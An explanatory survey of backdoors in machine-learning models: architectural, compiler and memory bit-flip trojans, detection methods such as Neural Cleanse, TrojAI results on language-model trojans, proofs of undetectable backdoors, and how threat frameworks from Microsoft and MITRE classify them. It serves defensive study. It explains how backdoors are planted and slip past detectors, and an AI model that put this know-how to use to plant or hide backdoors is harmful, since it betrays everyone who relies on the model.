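Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, class architectural backdoors separately from data poisoning and weight backdoors. They cite an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after the weights were reset and trained on clean ImageNet data, while a BadNets backdoor's rate fell below 2%. Tang and colleagues' module falls between the classes because it changes the architecture but recognises the trigger through learned weights,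 so resetting those weights should disable it.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues expected that people could spot architectural backdoors by eye, because a direct route from the input to a late layer is unusual. But in a later study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch, according to Childress and colleagues.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports an even lower rate for models that handle both images and text. Fourteen people compared clean and backdoored code for two such models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Before they knew about the backdoors, eight preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP, for reasons such as coding style. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the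 one in BLIP. Several people flagged harmless code instead. The sample is small, but the participants probably didn't miss the backdoors for lack of suspicion, since they had been warned.

It is unclear whether anyone has used such backdoors outside research. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, but that total seems to include problems other than architectural backdoors. Some of the flagged models, including one called SoccerTwos, contain branches that look like backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these as suspected backdoors because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

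### The compiler and the computer's memory

A compiler often translates a trained model into instructions for the device it will run on. In his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it translates. ImpNet applies this idea to neural networks. As Childress and colleagues describe it, the compromised compiler inserts a trigger detector while the model is in an intermediate form, between its original definition and the final machine code. The detector responds only to an extremely specific pattern in the input, and accuracy on clean inputs does not change.

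The attacker needs control of the compiler but no access to the training data, and the model is never trained on a triggered example. The backdoor exists only in the compiled program, so the model's developer may have done everything properly, and inspecting the source code and weights will not reveal it. Childress and colleagues say that finding it would require reverse engineering the machine code.

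The Targeted Bit Trojan, by Rakin and colleagues, comes later still and changes the weights of a running model in the computer's memory. The attacker works out which stored bits to flip so that a trigger produces the chosen label. Gao and colleagues report that flipping 84 of 88 million bits was enough to plant a backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both clean accuracy and attack success dropped noticeably.

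An attacker could flip the bits with "rowhammer", a technique in which a program disturbs data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attacker's program must run on the same physical machine as the model, which can happen when cloud customers share hardware. According to Gao and colleagues, Rakin and colleagues did not carry out the rowhammer step, so their experiment shows how the flipped bits would affect the model but not that an attacker could flip them all in practice.

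The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and weights, and needs a small set of test samples to calculate the changes. The attack takes place after training has finished, so it cannot involve poisoning the victim's training data. Signing the model file doesn't help, because the file on disk never changes.

### Does "model poisoning" cover all of these?

Calling these attacks "model poisoning" would keep every backdoor under the heading of poisoning, but researchers disagree about what the term means. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) use it for attacks that alter a model's learned parameters after training, and list code poisoning separately. Gao and colleagues use it for attacks in which a participant in collaborative learning submits a manipulated model. Kiribuchi and colleagues define it to include tampering with either the model or its training program.

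Others do not count weight editing as poisoning. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, describe three routes to a backdoor: poisoning the training data, poisoning the data while also interfering with training, and changing the model directly "without poisoning the training data". Hong and colleagues contrast their own attack with poisoning, which they take to include both data poisoning and code poisoning.

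Tajalli and colleagues classify a handcrafted backdoor as model poisoning, but its inventors don't classify it as poisoning at all. *CatBack* classifies the altered loss code as code poisoning, while Kiribuchi and colleagues' guide classifies it as model poisoning.

The term "model poisoning" fits edited weights well enough, because the attacker tampers with the model itself and the defender knows to examine the weights. It can also cover the flipped bits, although the defender would have to examine the copy in memory. It fits the other cases less well. An architectural backdoor can be present before the model has any learned parameters, so the definition in *CatBack* excludes it. A compromised compiler leaves the trained model intact. The term can include these attacks only if "model" means everything from the training code to the running program, and a security team warned about model poisoning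 would then know very little about where to look. Naming what the attacker changed is more informative, whether that is the data, the training code, the architecture, the weights, the compiled program or the contents of memory.

### Which checks would find each kind?

In the table, "retraining from scratch" means the user discards the supplied weights and trains again on clean data, with the same code and architecture. "Weight inspection" includes tests that run the finished model to look for signs of a backdoor. Experiments support the retraining entries for handcrafted and architectural backdoors, while those for the other kinds follow from how the attacks work. The top row shows an ordinary poisoned dataset for comparison.

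| Where the backdoor comes from | Data filtering | Retraining from scratch | Weight inspection | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Can find it | Removes it only if the new data are clean | Sometimes finds it | Finds nothing |
| Added module | Finds nothing | Should disable it, because the module's weights are learned | The existing detectors that Tang and colleagues tried missed it | Could reveal the extra layers, if the reviewer can see the model's structure |
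| Weights set by hand | Finds nothing | Removes it | Difficult: Hong and colleagues found no clear sign in the statistics of the weights | Finds nothing |
| Altered training code | Finds nothing in the stored dataset | Plants it again if the user runs the same code | Can miss it, because the code can also train the model to evade detectors | Can find it |
| Architecture | Finds nothing | Does not remove it | Finds nothing unusual in the weights, since the detector is not stored there | Can find it, but most reviewers in two studies did not |
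| Compiler | Finds nothing | Does not help if the same compiler translates the new model | Finds nothing before compilation | Finds nothing in the model's own code; the reviewer would have to examine the compiler or its output |
| Bits changed in memory | Finds nothing | Replaces the altered weights, but the attacker can try again | Comes too early if done before deployment; would have to read the copy in memory | Finds nothing |

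## Can a planted backdoor be told from a natural weakness?

Tests for backdoors in a finished model look for signs that it misbehaves on some inputs, but networks that nobody has tampered with also misbehave. An attacker who studies an untampered image classifier can compute a small change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and its use evasion.

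Gu and colleagues distinguish planted backdoors from natural weaknesses by origin. They describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas their own attack introduces a backdoor. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a fix for adversarial examples, because neural networks are partly meant to treat inputs with a particular property differently.

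Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) also note in *Neural Cleanse* that a single backdoor trigger works on any image, while an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for. This distinction does not hold for a universal adversarial patch, which an attacker computes from an untampered model to fool it on many or all inputs. Gao and colleagues say such a patch can be seen as a "ghost" backdoor, because the weakness belongs to the model even though nobody put it there.

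Gao and colleagues name two remaining differences between a backdoor's trigger and a patch that exploits a natural weakness. An attacker can choose any trigger, such as a Post-it note, but has to accept whatever patch the model happens to be weak against. A trigger also usually works much more often than a patch, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

An attacker may have only partial freedom to choose a trigger. In the attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues on already trained models, the attacker picked the trigger's shape and position, but the network determined its colours. Inspecting a model also doesn't reveal whether someone chose a pattern or discovered it. Detectors rely on a trigger's strength because it is easier to measure.

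### Neural Cleanse

A backdoor makes one label easier to reach. To make a clean network label every picture a speed limit sign, an attacker would normally have to change a large part of each picture, but with a backdoored network a small sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label that can be reached with unusually small changes.

For each label y, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together form a possible trigger. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

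x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search minimises ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m| over a set of clean images. The loss ℓ is small when the network f gives the altered image x′ the label y. The term |m| is the sum of the values in the mask m, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts the weight λ so that the trigger makes the network label more than 99% of the images as y.

The method then finds the median trigger size and the median distance from it, and multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to get a typical spread. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by this spread. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. In a made-up example, the median trigger covers 80 pixels and the median distance is 10, so the spread is about 14.8. The method flags a label with a 20-pixel trigger, whose index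 is about 4, but not one with a 60-pixel trigger, whose index is about 1.3.

Wang and colleagues tested four networks they backdoored with BadNets and two face recognition networks from Liu, Ma and colleagues. All six had an index above 3, while all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. Sizes in the table are sums of mask values.

| Backdoored network | Labels | Planted trigger | Trigger found | Labels flagged wrongly |
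|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The method separated backdoored networks from clean ones perfectly, but it was less reliable at identifying which labels had backdoors. In the YouTube network it flagged 24 labels, only one of which had a planted backdoor. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because the other 23 are easier to attack than most. That is reasonable if the user wants to find weak labels, but a flagged label is poor evidence of tampering.

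The triggers found in the last two networks also differ from the planted ones, which shows that a planted backdoor can have triggers the attacker did not choose. They appear in another part of the image and are less than a sixth of the size, yet they work more than 97.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues think that strengthening particular neurons has side effects on others, so a wider range of patterns sets off the backdoor.

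The test relies on planted triggers being small and few. For the traffic signs, it stopped working when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, and it became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. Finding a trigger that affects only one class of image requires a separate search for every pair of labels. On the YouTube network, searching each label once already took 5.2 hours, although a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

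### Triggers that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse also assumes that clean networks have no unusually small triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) contradicts this assumption. The researchers downloaded 56 normally trained models and found at least one "natural backdoor" in every one. Many had several, often with smaller triggers than attackers plant. The researchers' detectors found 315 natural backdoors in total, while existing scanners found at most 65.

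They attribute these weaknesses mainly to what the training data contains. A network learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training set, including coincidences. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the network may rely on the grass to recognize cows.

An attacker can exploit a coincidence in the training data without tampering with the model. Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs has seen many schools with football pitches and few military bases with them. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base so that the classifier mistakes the base for a school. The example comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The pitch works like a trigger, but the people who trained the model did nothing malicious.

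### Two limits on detection

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this overlap is unavoidable without assumptions about the data. They consider a defender who has a training set and wants to find the examples an attacker added.

In a set of pet photographs, every animal with a red collar might be labeled "dog". An attacker may have added those photographs to make a red collar the trigger, or dog owners may simply like red collars, which would make the collar an ordinary feature of the data. The files could be identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the files can't reliably tell them apart.

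Defenders can still detect some backdoors despite this argument, because they usually know something about their data. If the training set contains an image of a stop sign with a yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit", a person who knows that stickers don't change a sign's meaning can see that the label is wrong. This knowledge doesn't help against clean-label attacks, in which every label looks right.

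Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, often unstated. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set, and from this they derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. The assumption could fail if an attacker used a weak trigger or if the data contained a stronger, naturally occurring feature.

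*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different limit. It gives two constructions for a setting in which a dishonest trainer delivers a finished model and the user wants to know whether it has a backdoor.

The first uses digital signatures. The trainer takes an honestly trained model and adds a check for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. If the check finds one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a user who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. However, a user who can read the model might notice the added check.

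The second construction hides the backdoor even from users who have the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose early weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer runs the correct training algorithm but draws the random weights from a secretly structured distribution. No efficient test can distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

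An attacker who has the key can change the model's answer on almost any input by altering the input slightly. The alteration varies with each input, so Neural Cleanse has no fixed trigger to reconstruct. The altered inputs look like adversarial examples, but finding them efficiently requires the key.

The proofs rest on unproven hardness assumptions, and the second construction does not cover the large networks that companies deploy, in which training adjusts all the weights. A user may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to do this in some cases by adding noise to inputs and averaging the answers. But if the hardness assumptions hold, their proofs rule out a general test that would certify any model as free of backdoors.

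### The TrojAI programme

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched TrojAI, a programme to build practical backdoor detectors. IARPA ran it with the Army Research Office. Work started in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests.

The programme assumed that a buyer had outsourced the training and received a finished model. Research teams wrote detectors that estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST ran these detectors offline on models that the teams had never seen, so nobody could inspect the models by hand. In total, the testers created 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The largest had 9 billion parameters.

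The first round, in June 2020, used images of traffic signs with coloured polygons as triggers. Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were colour filters over the whole image. The programme also covered language models, malware detectors and agents that move around simulated worlds.

TrojAI defined a trojan in the usual way, by a network's specific response to a specific trigger. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is awkward for detection. A network that consistently gets one kind of input wrong may have a trojan or just be badly trained. If a patch on the image causes the error, the patch may be a trigger or an adversarial example.

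To keep trojans distinct from natural weaknesses, the testers made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. Ordinary downloaded models have had no such preparation, so it may be harder to separate trojans from natural weaknesses in them with a detector.

Even so, in nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were misjudged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models had received more adversarial training than other clean models. That training was supposed to make clean models easier to recognise, but it may have made some of them harder to recognise, although the analysis did not establish a cause.

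In a further experiment, the testers looked for natural triggers in models from the eleventh round, which classified traffic signs. They computed patches similar in size and position to the planted triggers and measured how often each worked. In many of the trojaned models, the testers rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those patches, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. They report that no natural patch of this kind worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time.

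The testers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's scores. The report's closing chapter, however, says that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The experiment's result also seems to conflict with the earlier study of 56 downloaded models, in which natural triggers were often smaller than planted ones. But the experiment covered only patches that resembled one round's triggers, on models the testers had hardened, while the earlier study looked for many kinds of weakness.

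The gap in strength also depends on the attacker. TrojAI selected trojans that worked nearly every time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need such reliability. The organisers of a 2024 competition planted 16 trojans in an image classifier. Eight of the triggers were everyday objects, such as a fork that made the classifier label an image as a cicada. These eight worked between 17.6% and 42.8% of the time, so a detector that treated only very reliable triggers as planted would miss them all.

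The programme's two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models, when the detector had other models for comparison. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It needed more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

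In the third round, a combination of detectors from three teams had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.148, about 0.08 lower than the best combination from a single team. A detector that always answered "50%" would have an error of 0.693.

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) called it unclear whether a detector for one kind of trigger or model would work on another. Six years later, Reese and colleagues reported that detection methods for images often failed on text and that adapting them took significant work.

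### Detecting backdoors in language models

The final report came out in January 2026, but its experiments on language models used test sets from 2023 and 2024. The experiments measure detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. ROC-AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. The test set contained only 12 models, and the trojans were easy to find. The testers had trained each model to respond to an exact phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model had seen the phrase so often that it completed the phrase after the first word. A later round used a less predictable response, in which the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

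The perfect scores did not hold for weaker trojans. When the testers ran the same four detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, results varied widely and in the worst case were roughly as poor as guessing. Results were better in an earlier round on question answering. The weaker trojans there mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of attack success, compared with the minimum of 0.75 in the original round, but the detectors' median loss of ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Weak trojans are therefore not always harder to find, but a detector that does well on strong trojans may still miss them.

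The testers also tried linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers as it processes a prompt. For each trojan in 40 models, they averaged these numbers over prompts that set off the trojan and over prompts that did not, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new prompts. At each model's best layer, the probes averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.935. The probes did better when the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger (0.998) than when the response could come anywhere later (0.865). The signal was usually clear by the fourth layer.

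These probes show that a trojan leaves a recognisable trace when it is active. But the testers needed examples of the trigger to build the probes, and a buyer who had such examples would already know about the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract topic instead of a fixed phrase.

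### Behaviour or origin

The TrojAI report uses "trojan" in two ways. Its introduction describes a trojaned model as one that somebody deliberately altered. The chapter on image classifiers treats "natural vulnerability" as the better term for an accidental weakness, since "trojan" implies intent. But the chapter on language models counts unintended "natural trojans" as one of two types of trojan.

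If a backdoor is defined by behaviour, an inspector can in principle identify one from the model alone. A model that labels every road sign "speed limit" when a small pattern is added has a backdoor, whether the weakness was planted or natural. This definition suits someone who wants to repair the model. Wang and colleagues removed backdoors by retraining each network to give correct labels on images with the reconstructed trigger, which cut the original triggers' success rate to 6.7% or less. They treated the wrongly flagged labels the same way, which lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and they did not need to know that those weaknesses were natural.

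If backdoors are defined by their origin, the same pattern is a backdoor only when somebody planted it. Determining whether somebody did usually takes evidence from outside the model, such as training records or a trusted earlier copy. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when they could compare a model with the one it was fine-tuned from and look for odd changes.

The origin of a weakness matters when the user decides what to do beyond repairing the model. If the vendor planted a trigger, the user should distrust the vendor's other models, including those that pass every test. If the weakness came from the training data by accident, other vendors' models trained on the same data may share it, in which case switching to one of them would not help.

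## How did backdoors and the model supply chain enter threat frameworks?

A threat framework condenses research on attacks into a list that engineers or security staff can check a system against. The people who write it give each attack a name and a heading, so they have to decide whether to classify backdoors as a kind of poisoning.

It is unclear which framework listed backdoors first. One early example is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, November 2019), which has separate entries for backdoors and the model supply chain. The group, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard University, had developed an initial version of the list in 2018, so the two entries may be older than the published text. The group also cites two surveys from 2018 as earlier classifications of deliberate attacks.

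### Microsoft and Harvard's list

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their list of machine learning failures for software developers, security teams, lawyers and policymakers. They counted more than 200 papers from the previous two years on how attackers could make machine learning fail, far more than most of these readers could follow. The list has 11 attacks and 6 accidental failures, such as errors in a system that nobody tested under realistic conditions. They revised it after working with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. They report that Microsoft then used the list to change how the whole company develops software, so the choice of entries affected what its engineers looked for.

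Four of the 11 attacks relate to backdoors. Siva Kumar and colleagues record what each one compromises. They define confidentiality as letting only authorised parties access data and models, and integrity as letting only authorised parties modify the system.

| Entry | Example | What it compromises | Violates traditional access or authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Poisoning attack | Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations | Integrity | No |
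| 8. Malicious ML provider recovering training data | A provider reconstructs faces and texts from a customer's model | Confidentiality | Yes |
| 9. Attacking the ML supply chain | An attacker tampers with a shared model in the Caffe Model Zoo | Integrity | Yes |
| 10. Backdoor ML | A provider trains a sign classifier that reads stop signs with a sticker as speed limits | Confidentiality and integrity | Yes |

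Entries 9 and 10 both draw on BadNets. Footnotes in the PDF version cite it for the audit of the Model Zoo and for the attack on outsourced training, and the description of a backdoor also follows it closely. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that researchers were extending the attack to text processing, with a speaker's accent as the trigger.

Siva Kumar and colleagues misreport one result of the audit. They describe a mismatched hash as "indicating tampering", but Gu and colleagues, who found it, suspected a forgotten update. A policymaker who read only the framework could conclude that someone had already attacked a popular model. In the web version, the claim is harder to check because the reference number beside it leads to a paper on stealing models.

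The supply chain entry also describes an attacker who checks "malicious code" into a popular model. A security team that took the entry literally might scan its downloads for malware and think it was protected, but such scans miss learned backdoors.

The boundary between entries 9 and 10 is unclear. The short description of entry 9 covers models compromised during download, while the longer description covers models compromised on the hosting site. Entry 10 combines a route (outsourced training) with an effect (a hidden response to a trigger). Uploading a backdoored model to a public repository therefore fits entry 9 by route and entry 10 by effect.

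The attack by Chen and colleagues is even harder to place. They added photographs of people in glasses to someone else's training set, which counts as poisoning if attacks are classified by method. The result is a backdoor, but entry 10 is for backdoors planted by a malicious provider, and this attack doesn't involve one. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide poisoning into an indiscriminate kind and a targeted kind that makes the model misclassify "specific examples". Images that share a trigger fit the targeted kind only loosely.

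### Does the attacker break a rule?

Developers and lawyers tended to compare attacks on machine learning with familiar ones such as data theft, and the group wanted to use the table's final column to show where the comparison fails. For example, the people who corrupted Tay only had to talk to it, as any Twitter user could, whereas an ordinary intruder gets into a system without permission.

Siva Kumar and colleagues say yes for entries 9 and 10 because a trusted party misuses its access. But they doubt that existing law fits either case well. For a backdoor from an outside trainer, the answer may depend on the contract between the trainer and the customer. For a doctored model in a public repository, they ask whether:

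- the repository fails in a duty of care if it does not check the models it hosts;
- prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to punish the person who tampered with the model;
- a developer who used the model in good faith is liable for the harm to customers.

They leave all three questions open.

The column appears to separate backdoors from poisoning by whether the attack breaks a rule about access, which works for the examples but not for the attacks in general. Whether an attack breaks such a rule depends mostly on who the attacker is and how the data reach the model. Chen and colleagues imagined an insider on a data collection team. That insider is also a trusted party who misuses access, so the column's answer should be yes, even though the method is poisoning. A stranger could also publish a poisoned dataset and leave a backdoor in the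 model of anyone who trained on it, without breaking any rule about access.

The group's definition of integrity causes a further problem. If integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, breaching it should require an unauthorised party. Yet in the list, poisoning compromises integrity without violating access or authorisation. Both can be true if the attacker has permission to send messages but not to change the model, although the list does not include this distinction. The distinction fits the dishonest trainer less well, because the customer has authorised that trainer to set every weight.

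Adam Shostack, who writes and teaches about threat modelling (working out in advance what could go wrong with a system), criticised the column in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. His example was the list's first entry, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier gives the wrong result. The list classifies this attack as needing no special privileges. Shostack diagrammed the hospital system and pointed out that the attacker would need special privileges to put the altered image back into the store of clinical images. He also considered altering the image to be tampering, a long-established kind of misuse.

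His objection also applies to the list's medical example of poisoning. Researchers replaced or added records until these made up 8% of a dataset on the blood-thinning drug warfarin, and the model's recommended dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. In a real hospital, an attacker would probably need permission to write to the patient records. Whether poisoning breaks an access rule depends on where the training data come from, so a yes or no leaves out information that a diagram would show.

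Shostack wanted the group either to show the system and the attacker's position in it, or to define "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely. He also asked whether the new attacks needed their own list or could be treated as cases of STRIDE, a classification that security engineers already used, whose six categories include tampering. Poisoned data and edited weights would then both count as tampering with different parts of the system. This would avoid the dispute over the word "poisoning", but it would not remind engineers to look for a trigger. Shostack left the choice open, and noted that the people who worry about attacks on private data are often not the ones who look after software dependencies.

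### Three accounts of a backdoor

Microsoft published two companion documents in the same month. The first, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), turned the list into guidance for reviewing a product's design. It compares each attack with a familiar one, suggests precautions and rates the attack's severity.

| Entry | Parallel in ordinary security | Main precautions | Severity |
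|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted data poisoning | A compromised computer that lets an attacker stay on a network | Watch for changes in the training data; remove suspicious examples; use algorithms that tolerate some poison | Critical |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | A logged-in user who disables an important service | The same | Important |
| Attacking the ML supply chain | An app store that unknowingly hosts malware | Rely on fewer outside models and datasets; control access and encrypt connections | Critical |
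| Backdoor ML | A compromised system for software updates | Train sensitive models in-house; use data from trusted sources; examine the arrangement with the provider | Critical |

The precautions differ, so the table supports the practical case for separate entries. Marshall and colleagues ask reviewers whether they use ready-made models from third parties or send their data to an outside company for training, the steps that Gu and colleagues had warned about.

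Some of the precautions are poorly matched to the attacks. One defence against poisoning rejects training examples that have a negative impact on the model, but examples that plant a well-made backdoor could pass that test. In-house training removes the risk of a dishonest trainer but doesn't protect against a poisoned public dataset or altered training code. It also gives up the savings that led users to outsource.

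The entry on the supply chain does not mention hashes or signatures, although Gu and colleagues had recommended signed models. The entry on backdoors does not mention any test of the finished model, such as Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Marshall and colleagues say that the damage is "already done" by the time anyone discovers the threat, and that the user can then trust neither the model nor any training data from the provider. A user who has to buy a model can therefore do little beyond choosing the provider carefully.

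Marshall and colleagues rank data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because standard ways to detect or prevent it were lacking and unvetted public datasets were widely used. Detection methods were lacking at least as much for backdoors in finished models. Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning, supply chain attacks and backdoors all as critical, so their severity ratings don't separate poisoning from backdoors.

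Their definition of a backdoor is also different. In the guide, an outside trainer tampers with the training data and delivers a "trojaned" model that makes chosen mistakes, such as passing a certain virus as harmless. The entry never mentions a trigger, so it covers some attacks that are not backdoors in the usual sense. For example, a trainer could use targeted poisoning to make the model misread one particular file that nobody alters afterwards. The entry also leaves out models whose weights a trainer edits by hand, because it refers to tampering with data.

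The other companion, also by Marshall and colleagues, is a bug bar, a table that security staff use to sort reported flaws. In the copy now on Microsoft's website, the row "Backdoored Algorithm from Malicious ML Provider" describes a provider who uses the model to recover the customer's private training data, with no trigger and no wrong answers. The wording is similar to entry 8 of the original list, where Siva Kumar and colleagues also call the provider's algorithm "backdoored". The bug bar has no row for a model that responds to a trigger.

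This affects anyone who has to file a report. If a customer found that a sticker made a sign classifier fail, the row with "backdoored" in its name would be the wrong one. Staff would need to know how the backdoor got there, because they would have to use the supply chain row if the model came from a repository, or the data poisoning row if somebody had corrupted the dataset.

The three documents have the same authors and publication date, but they variously describe a backdoor as a hidden response to a trigger, a set of chosen mistakes, and a leak of private data. Some of the inconsistency in later frameworks may arise similarly, when writers shorten an entry while adapting it for a new audience and lose the part that distinguished it.

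### A matrix for security analysts

Microsoft also surveyed 28 organisations, including large companies, smaller firms, governments and non-profits, about attacks on machine learning. It reported in October 2020 that 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure their systems, and that security analysts generally saw the risk as a future one. Because the sample was small, the figure is better evidence that many organisations were unprepared than of the exact share. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* later gave the result as 89 percent of organisations, which makes the sample seem larger than it was.

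The same article also changes a forecast. Microsoft had quoted the research firm Gartner as predicting that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Eidson applies the prediction to 30% of all cyberattacks, a far larger number. As with the mismatched hash, the claim became more alarming when a second organisation repeated it.

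Microsoft responded to the survey by helping to create a framework in a format that analysts already knew. It worked with MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, and 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the methods hackers use against company networks. ATT&CK is a table in which each column lists techniques for achieving one tactic, meaning an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) uses the same layout and mixes new techniques for attacking machine learning systems with ordinary ones such as phishing.

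Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed each attack as a whole. A matrix instead divides an attack into parts according to what each part does for the attacker, so one backdoor attack can appear in several columns.

The initial access column contains a technique called "Pre-trained ML Model with Backdoor". Its description is broader than its title and covers the compromise of any part of the supply chain, including graphics processors, data, data labelers, software and models. The description does not explain what a backdoor is or mention a trigger, so an analyst would not learn from it that the model might behave normally until it received a certain input.

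The trigger appears in a different column, defence evasion, in an entry called "Model Poisoning", which describes a backdoored model in the usual sense. According to MITRE, an innocent user may introduce such a model through the supply chain, or it may result from data poisoning. The entry uses "model poisoning" for any backdoored model, however the victim came to have it.

The same column has a separate entry for data poisoning, which also assumes a backdoor. The attacker changes the data or labels to embed a weakness in the model, then activates it later with the trigger. Two of the entry's examples create backdoors, through an open-source dataset or through changed labels. A third example is the exception, because it adds noise that lowers the model's accuracy, which Gao and colleagues call conventional poisoning. The matrix has no separate entry for targeted poisoning without a trigger,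 such as Shafahi and colleagues' fish example.

Defence evasion is an odd heading for these attacks because in ATT&CK it covers ways to escape detection. That fits a backdoor in a malware scanner that lets one virus through, but not one in a traffic sign classifier, which isn't there to detect attackers.

The matrix separates model files that run an attacker's program from learned backdoors more clearly than Microsoft's earlier list did. It lists such files under execution and persistence as "Unsafe ML Model Execution," with pickle as the example. But it also uses "backdoor" in the older sense of ordinary malicious code. An entry taken from ATT&CK describes attackers who put such backdoors in container images, the packages in which companies distribute software to cloud servers.

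Microsoft said that it and MITRE had seeded the matrix with attacks they had "vetted to be effective" against working commercial systems. The matrix is meant to list only "known bad". A technique that only researchers have used could meet both standards, so the entry on backdoored models is not evidence that criminals had planted any. MITRE also warned that the matrix does not rank risks.

The publicity blurred the distinction between backdoors and evasion. In MITRE's announcement, its chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that a sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign. That could describe either BadNets or the evasion of a model that nobody had altered. A manufacturer would have to check its supplier to prevent the first and make the model more robust to prevent the second. Clancy also thought that people often overstate the risks of AI, and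 that attackers of power grids and similar systems would usually try other methods first.

### ATLAS divides one attack into steps

Eidson reports that MITRE, Microsoft and a larger group of partners released version 2.0 in spring 2021 under a new name, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The public website followed in June, according to the release notes from MITRE (2021). That version had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen tactics came from ATT&CK. The two new ones were apparently gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, since they are the only tactics dated May 2021 in MITRE's *ATLAS* data.

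The same data show that the entries for supply chain compromise, model tampering and poisoned training data were created on 13 May 2021. MITRE has since renamed some of them. A copy of the website from the end of March 2022 preserves early names and definitions, but MITRE had already reorganised the material on backdoors considerably by then.

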